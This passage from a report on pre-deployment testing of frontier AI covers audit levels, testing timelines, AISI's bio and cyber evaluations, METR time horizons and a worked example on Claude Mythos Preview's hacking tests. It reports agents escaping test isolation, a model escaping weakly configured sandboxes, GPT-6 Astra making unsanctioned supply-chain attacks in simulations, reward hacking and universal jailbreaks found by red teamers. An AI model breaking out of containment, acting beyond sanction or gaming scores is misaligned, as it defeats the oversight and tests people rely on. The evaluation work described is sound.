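| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals and training data; any system or decision | Sabotaged monitoring; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware and facilities, with short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

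An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks of API access it found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor accepts from the company without checking. Only AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who suspects the company of cheating whenever it can.

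Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that might do these audits, so they have an interest in more audits being done. The scale is useful even to a reader who discounts the recommendation, because an auditor who uses it has to state what they could not have detected.

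The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. AAL-1 includes access to logits, the raw scores used to compute a model's word probabilities, but Charnock and colleagues class this access as deeper than Level 1.

### Days rather than weeks

The EU Code says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Most published testing times are much shorter. The table draws mainly on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. miclchen compiled the list from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results.

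| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly within one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
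| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the Code's figure. METR first received a version four weeks before release, although its testing took three weeks. The list may not be typical, because it covers only cases in which someone disclosed the time, and developers often don't.

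Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. They run the tests they already have and find the obvious problems. An alarming result after three days still matters, but a reassuring one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Apollo received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, for a launch on 5 February. It expected to need significant time to develop the required experiments, and it declined to provide a formal assessment. That decision was probably more useful to readers of the system card than a hurried result would have been.

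### When the released model differs from the tested one

Evaluators often start by testing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. For example, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, its raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a two-week window can leave less time than that for usable testing. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The results in the published report all date from after the bug notice, except those clearly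 marked as coming from an early checkpoint.

How much a difference between the tested and released models matters depends on the test result. If an early checkpoint can carry out a cyberattack, the released model probably can too, unless the developer has removed the ability or added safeguards. A failure is a less reliable guide to the released model, since more training may supply whatever was missing. Tests of safeguards are the least reliable guide if the developer is still changing the filters.

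Starting earlier gives evaluators more time, but the model they test may then differ more from the one released. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release. A sensible compromise would be to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat a small, fixed part of it on the final one.

The product can also change while the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the system around a model, such as a new tool or a looser filter. A model that could only describe an attack during the test might be able to carry it out once the developer connects it to a computer.

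A developer could also swap versions on purpose. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an official emissions test and changed how they ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such a detector, because it usually knows when the tests are happening and controls the model throughout. The paper describes an incentive to swap versions but cites no case of a developer doing so. It suggests giving every version an arbitrary identification number that is hard to fake, so that outsiders could check that the tested and released versions match without learning anything about how the model works. At AAL-2, auditors would instead compare statistical signatures of the two versions' output.

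### Keeping the developer's secrets and the evaluator's

Developers worry most about theft of the weights, but evaluators can do most of their work through an API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Some risk remains. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and a stolen login to a helpful-only model would give a criminal an assistant that doesn't refuse. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

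METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the evaluator's precautions. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its output. It checks new employees' backgrounds, trains them with mock questioning and audits its security at least once a year. Staff must also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to a model, since a few such denials would reveal which ones it does have.

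For deeper access, Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting the "clean room" used in company mergers, where a separate team examines confidential files and takes no part in decisions that could use them. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file an evaluator opens.

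Supporting outside evaluators also takes staff time. According to the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A commenter who appeared to know the arrangement said that Anthropic was overhauling its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running for METR, and that both organisations kept changing their contacts. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a dedicated liaison, which would have helped with at least the changing contacts.

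They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its costs, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. But this shows only that companies find the present, fairly shallow access worthwhile, and they might not feel the same about opening their training data.

Evaluators also have information they want to keep private, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals neglect this. They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to keep private, P_E, also overlaps with what the owner needs, R_M.

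A developer has good reason to check that an evaluator with a helpful-only model stays within the agreed limits, but a developer that watches the queries also sees the test questions. That risks contamination, and the developer could also tune its model to the test. Some questions contain information that a government wants to keep secret. Developers may promise "zero data retention", meaning that they won't store the queries, but evaluators may have no way to verify this. To read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, METR had to use a service without even that promise.

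One remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' material and tells each only what it needs to know, although developers would have to give up some control. Cryptography might eventually do the same job. Existing cryptographic work mainly protects the developer, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of none that could prove a company was not logging an evaluator's queries. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that hide data even from the machine's operator, are more developed. Anthropic and AISI have tried them with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

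The main objection to hiding tests from developers is that developers know best how to get results out of their own models. After an early METR audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can share its knowledge of the model instead, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-5.6 Sol when it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside assessments. Such a guide can improve a test without the developer seeing the questions.

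## Designing a test before release

Evaluators who get a model for only a few days have to design most of the test before it arrives. The AI Security Institute (AISI) plans, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report. The draft sets out the tasks, the scoring rules, the human or model scores for comparison and the kind of headline the results might support. AISI leaves only the final prompts and settings until it has the model. This saves time and makes it harder to pick a convenient measure after seeing the results.

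AISI also aims to run its tests in order of the effort they take. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something alarming or surprising, AISI spends a week or two on closer work by hand. A large jump in ability can justify several weeks of expert attacks and studies with human participants. This order makes sense only if the automated tests rarely miss a danger, which AISI described as an open question.

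### What the test should show

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators distinguishes three claims a test might support. Each claim calls for a different harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory during the test.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What the evaluator should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, budget, cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
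| The safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack by a defined kind of adversary | Which safeguards were on, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The harness, the cost and any known limitations |

Suppose models A and B each try 100 long tasks in the same plain harness, and A completes 30 while B completes 20. That is fair evidence that A is better in that harness, but B might be able to do some of the other 80 tasks in a different one, because the plain harness may have lost information that B needed halfway through. OpenAI saw this kind of effect when it tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks, where the model did better with compaction, a method of keeping the relevant parts of a long working record.

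A shared harness can also favor some models over others. OpenAI suggests its own coding tool, Codex, as one option for comparing coding agents from different developers. OpenAI's models may well be better suited to Codex than competitors' models are, so an evaluator who wanted a fair comparison would do better to run every model in several harnesses. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its own models in Codex, which is easier to accept because many customers will use them that way.

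OpenAI does not cover how to test what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it would deceive its users. A harness that lets a model work longer may also change how it misbehaves, and OpenAI thinks this needs more research.

AISI says its method starts with a risk model, which describes how a particular kind of person could use an AI system to cause a particular harm. If the risk model is about beginners, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations. The risk model also determines how many areas the test has to cover. AISI found that a model's skill can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind doesn't rule out danger in another. In the longer term, AISI aims to define in advance which results would cross a danger threshold. Without such a definition, a test can support a claim about a model's ability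 but still leave a government unsure whether to worry.

### AISI's chemistry and biology tests

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can sometimes reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. AISI therefore relies more on open-ended questions. It has two private sets of these, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique.

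Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes how AISI writes question-answer evaluations. A common mistake was to write questions that sounded like an exam rather than like something a real user would ask. AISI also tries to avoid questions that a simple internet search would answer. People or AI systems attempt each question in two or three trial rounds, and AISI revises any whose answers are hard to grade.

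Typical answers run to between 100 and 400 words, and paying experts to read them all would cost too much. A language model grades them instead, following guidance from experts that defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. To see how far to trust this automatic grader, AISI has experts grade some of the same answers and calculates Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

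Perfect agreement scores 1, and chance-level agreement scores 0. AISI typically gets 0.75 to 0.90 on its finished question sets, which means the grader and the experts disagree 10% to 25% as much as they would by chance. A grader that works on one model's answers may fail on another's, so AISI usually has experts grade 50 answers per question set from each new system. AISI has since published a statistical framework for assessing such graders.

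A model's score also needs a human score for comparison. On the AI Security Institute's questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute reported that by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, which would mean a score of about 61% in biology.

Human scores depend on who takes the test, how long they have, whether they can search the web and how they are paid. AISI tried paying a basic rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, but some people typed a short wrong answer to hard questions and moved on. For large experiments, AISI now asks colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme. A careless human baseline makes a model look more capable than it is, and therefore more dangerous in a risk test.

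To test whether a model can guide someone through a biology experiment, and not just recall facts about biology, AISI asks it to write a laboratory protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions that would take an expert several hours to produce. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, explain the scoring with a harmless example, the genetic engineering of a petunia. The automatic grader works up a scale from 0 to 10 and stops at the first level whose requirements the protocol fails to meet. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and wouldn't work. The grader marks each protocol ten times, and AISI takes the median. A separate score gives partial credit, because on this scale an otherwise excellent protocol with one fatal gap would get the same low mark as a poor one.

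On the petunia task, the grader judged feasible 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts then checked a small sample of the protocols that had passed and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The grader had often failed to enforce a requirement that models name the exact piece of DNA they would use to carry the new gene. The 86% is therefore probably too high. The experts looked only at protocols that had passed, so they couldn't tell how many good ones the grader had rejected.

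AISI could make the grader stricter or drop the requirement, depending on whether the detail matters in practice. To find out which details matter, it had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory.

The most direct evidence comes from human uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus, and found that the odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds aren't the same as probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be about 34%. These studies are slow and expensive, so AISI uses the automated tests as a cheaper indication of what the results would be.

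AISI's troubleshooting questions test whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong, which asking for a written plan doesn't test. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and by late 2025 the best models scored a little over 80%. In another version, a beginner asks about a photograph, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish. Models first beat experts on those questions in mid-2025.

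OpenAI advises other evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where they can, as AISI does here, to limit contamination.

### Elicitation and budget

A model that completes a task fairly can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been held back by the set-up. A capability score from a weak harness is therefore a lower bound. Testers can't easily tell how much higher the true ability is without building a better harness.

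The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much a model's harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control logic around it, affects its success on AISI's own cyber tasks. Staff spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, and its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed. On the public benchmark SWE-bench, the best harnesses in late 2024 raised average success by almost 40% over a simple one. That gap has since narrowed, but AISI isn't sure whether harnesses matter less now or the benchmark has become too easy to show the difference.

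Budget has a similar effect. On AISI's cyber ranges, performance was still rising at the largest budget AISI tried. A low success rate may also understate the risk. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, one success costs c/p on average. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $20 an attempt therefore needs an average of $400 per success, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting this cost alongside the success rate.

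Elicitation can also make a score too high. An evaluator who adjusts the prompts until the model passes a set of questions may only have fitted the prompts to those questions. AISI guards against this by taking its worked examples from one set of questions, tuning its techniques on another and measuring the final score on a third. Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut, can also inflate a score, so a score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the successes are genuine.

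AISI admits that its elicitation is incomplete. It often has no fine-tuning access, doesn't give models the largest possible budgets and doesn't always build a harness for each one. Evaluators can partly make up for such gaps by asking the developer questions. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of them, and METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading.

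Elicitation makes models harder to compare. If an evaluator spends two weeks on model A and two days on model B, the difference in their scores may reflect the difference in effort. Identical prompts don't fully solve this because models respond differently to the same set-up. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that some respond especially well to worked examples, while others are sensitive to the temperature setting. A shared set-up at least makes the evaluator's choices visible and keeps them from changing with every release.

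### METR's time horizon

OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as a good use of a fixed set-up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method METR used until autumn 2026.

METR starts with well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable timings for them.

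Next METR chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. In the original study, METR ran each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Staff check the runs for reward hacking and for signs that the model ran out of tokens. The thousand or so runs should take a day, but software breaks and tasks need repair, so the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

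Finally METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7. The curve predicts 67% success on two-hour tasks and 33% on eight-hour tasks, and an 80% time horizon of about one hour.

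These are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's set-up is less fixed than OpenAI's description suggests. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and curve for every model in a batch, but it may run one model in a simple agent loop and another in Claude Code or Codex. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a harness that severely limited one model would make the comparison worse. When METR enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up.

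*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Within a year, METR was running out of long tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

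In November 2026 METR published an update that added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months. At that rate, time horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they double every seven months.

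METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on those. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

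In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

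Time horizons are better for comparing models than for describing what a model can do at work. METR says its task times resemble those of a new employee or freelancer, and that an expert who already knew the project would often be quicker. AISI measures time horizons on its own cyber tasks, using experts' estimates of how long each task takes. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends.

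### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguard tests need people who are skilled at breaking safeguards. Red teamers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. A method of getting past the safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

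When attackers always succeed, the useful measurement is how much work they needed, which AISI counts in expert hours. In one test on biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The work can take far longer against another developer's defences or a later model's. Six months after that first test, experts needed more than seven hours to break a different system, and they had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a beginner would need longer than an expert.

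Hours are a rough unit because they depend on the subject and on the skill and luck of a few people. Some developers have concentrated their defences on biology, and AISI often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects. A test that covers only biological requests can therefore make a model seem better protected than it is. A more capable model does not necessarily have stronger safeguards, either. In data from a public attack contest, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

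OpenAI recommends deciding beforehand what sort of attacker the test represents. If the claim is that safeguards can withstand experts, the red team should have the time and custom software that experts would have. A test with only simple prompts supports a much narrower claim. Giving the red team more resources than the attacker would have can exaggerate the danger. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the harmful cyber requests in their test.

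AISI asks developers for a helpful-only model as well as the version they plan to release, so that it can judge how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Without that comparison, testers could mistake a jailbreak that produced confident nonsense for a serious breach. In AISI's tests the jailbreaks were serious, because the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

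Red teamers also explore abilities that nobody has written a test for. AISI may give them a series of steps in a crime and ask them to judge how much the model helps with each, or give them only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money. This can reveal things that a question set would miss, but the experts usually try each scenario only once, so the result depends heavily on chance.

### Inspect and the isolation of tests

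AISI runs its tests in its Inspect framework, which handles long conversations with a model, gives agents their tools and sends answers to an automatic grader. An evaluator can write a task once and run it on many models. AISI has also released Inspect Cyber, a version for building and running hacking tests with AI agents. METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect when it enlarged its time horizon suite. Epoch AI and several national institutes also use Inspect. A common framework makes it easier for one organization to repeat another's test, although a bug in it could affect all of their results.

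Isolating tests from real systems has become more urgent. In 2026, agents in several cyber tests got outside the test and reached them, as in the Hugging Face attack that METR investigated.

Evaluators have long taken precautions against theft. AISI, for example, hires security specialists to try to break into its own systems. A hacking test also needs safeguards to stop the model from attacking systems outside the test, because the model has both the tools and the instructions to attack. The evaluator has to confirm that the test machines have no route to anything real, even if the model has been told that its targets are simulated.

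A model tested with no internet connection may score lower than a real attacker's model, which could look things up online. An evaluator can copy the necessary documents and software into the test network beforehand. This takes preparation, but the model still can't find the answers on the web.

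## A worked example: British cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, largely because it was so good at hacking. Roughly 50 companies got access, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. They could use it only for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing. Almost nobody else could check Anthropic's account of the model, but AISI had tested its hacking skills before the announcement.

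### Anthropic's claims and AISI's early checkpoint

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the model a step change in finding and exploiting software flaws. With little human help, it could find zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and in many cases turn them into working attacks.

Some of the benchmark scores were less informative than that claim. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, the model solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

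Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and told it to build an attack that would run code chosen by the attacker. It did this very reliably. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and reran the test, and the model still outperformed its predecessors. In all, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a success was not a full break-in.

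AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within a week of the announcement but didn't say in it how long the testing took. Anthropic's staff first got an early version on 24 February, so AISI probably had the model for at most six weeks before the launch.

AISI's copy was an early checkpoint. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that AISI later received a newer one. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing partners got a much stronger version than the early one. Anthropic's own scores came from the final version unless it noted otherwise. Comparing AISI's April results with Anthropic's therefore meant comparing two versions of the model.

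The system card also briefly describes outside cyber tests of an early version. Anthropic doesn't name the tester, but the findings closely match AISI's.

### Flags and ranges

AISI used two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each task covers one skill, such as hacking a website, defeating weak cryptography or working out what a compiled program does.

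AISI sorts these 96 tasks into four levels by who could normally solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels and gives the number of tasks at each level in a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

| Level | Typical solver | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
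| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, and the attacker has to remember what worked and where the stolen passwords are. To test this, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish without help.

The range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. That takes 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI scores how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes, so a failed run still yields some information.

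The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. In both ranges, an attempt ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens.

### The scores

The early checkpoint succeeded 73% of the time on expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's report doesn't give the number of expert tasks behind that figure. If they were the eight in the table, the model made 40 attempts. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points if the attempts were independent. It would be about 16 points if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, because there would in effect be only eight observations. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the right figure probably lies in between.

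AISI reported that the early checkpoint completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The early checkpoint failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

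In May, AISI published results for the newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Other models soon caught up. In July and August, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, about as far as Opus 4.6 had reached five months earlier.

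AISI's later reports on new models have dealt more with the models' behaviour. In September, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the eventual victims will install. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a separate test of GPT-6 Astra's skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview's scores were remarkable in April, but they no longer show the most that AI can do.

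### What ten attempts can show

Six completions out of ten look much better than three, but ten attempts are very few. The Wilson interval is a good way to put a range on a success rate from so small a sample. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of n attempts, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the two ranges overlap a great deal. The simpler rule of plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable for samples this small. If a model fails all ten attempts, that rule gives an error of zero, as if ten failures proved that the model could never succeed, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

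By Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints were equally good, one or the other would get six or more of the nine completions in 20 attempts about 37% of the time by chance. The count on The Last Ones is therefore no real evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

Cooling Tower adds a little evidence. According to Epoch AI, every other model scored 0 out of 10 there. If that includes the early checkpoint, the chance that one of two equally good checkpoints would get all three completions is about 21%. An exact test that uses both ranges, but compares the checkpoints only within each range, lowers the figure to about 7%. That is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

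Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the April version was well ahead of both. This is more persuasive than the completion counts, because a lucky run on one range can't explain a lead across several benchmarks. But the index includes AISI's own tests, so it is not a completely separate check. The newer checkpoint probably was better, and AISI reasonably concluded that a model can change noticeably between versions with the same name.

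The comparison with older models is better supported. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had run six models on The Last Ones with the full budget, and none finished in a total of 40 attempts. If the early checkpoint had been no better than those six, the chance that all three completions would fall among its 10 attempts rather than the other 40 would be about 0.6%. The checkpoint also averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, which suggests it was better. AISI showed the spread between the best and worst runs but gave no standard error for the averages, so the precision of that lead is hard to judge.

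### More tokens, higher scores

A few years ago, the token limit hardly mattered in tests like these. The AI Security Institute explained that models lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes, so they mostly kept failing when given more tokens. It reported that this had since changed.

The change is clear on The Last Ones, which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported that Mythos Preview, like every earlier model, could not finish the attack.

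AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. AISI put the best models' 80% time horizon at about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

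The second figure is less solid than the first. The longest capture-the-flag task takes 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. In May AISI had written that, without the lower limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. It later produced an estimate using a fitting method that curbs extreme values. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos checkpoint solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, so the tasks had become too easy to tell the two models apart.

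AISI wrote in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably go on improving beyond that. This held for the early checkpoint. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, examined the newer one and found that its progress on The Last Ones had levelled off. They measured the rate of improvement at the limit as

g = ( score at the limit − score at half the limit ) / log₁₀ 2

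and called it a plateau when g was below one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the newer checkpoint gained less than 0.3 percentage points from its last 50 million tokens. On a range with 32 steps, that is about a tenth of a step.

Performance plateaued at a high average but below full completion, so on some runs the model was stuck and more tokens did not help. A different harness or a fresh start might have helped. McFadyen and colleagues used data from only five runs per model here, and three of the five models they examined were still improving at the token limit. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

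A score on these tests therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it. AISI now runs models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a trustworthy result.

### A network that nobody defends

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI did not claim more than this because of how it had built the test ranges.

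Nobody defends the network in either range, whereas a real company of any size would usually have security staff and software that watch for intruders, cut off suspicious machines and reset stolen passwords. A model therefore loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm, such as scanning every machine on the network or trying a hundred passwords. A human attacker who knew the network was undefended would also work differently.

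AISI also built a route to the target into the ranges. A real network may have no such route, or only one that requires an unknown flaw in up-to-date software. The outside tests in Anthropic's system card give some idea of the difference. The early version was good at escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off area of a computer) that had known weaknesses, but it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

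Other features of the tests may make the model look weaker than it would be in practice. AISI used a simple harness, and the token limit may have stopped some runs too early. A real attacker could also help the model when it got stuck. So the scores may understate what the model can do on an undefended network and overstate its chances on a defended one. AISI planned to add active defenders and alarms to new ranges, partly because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

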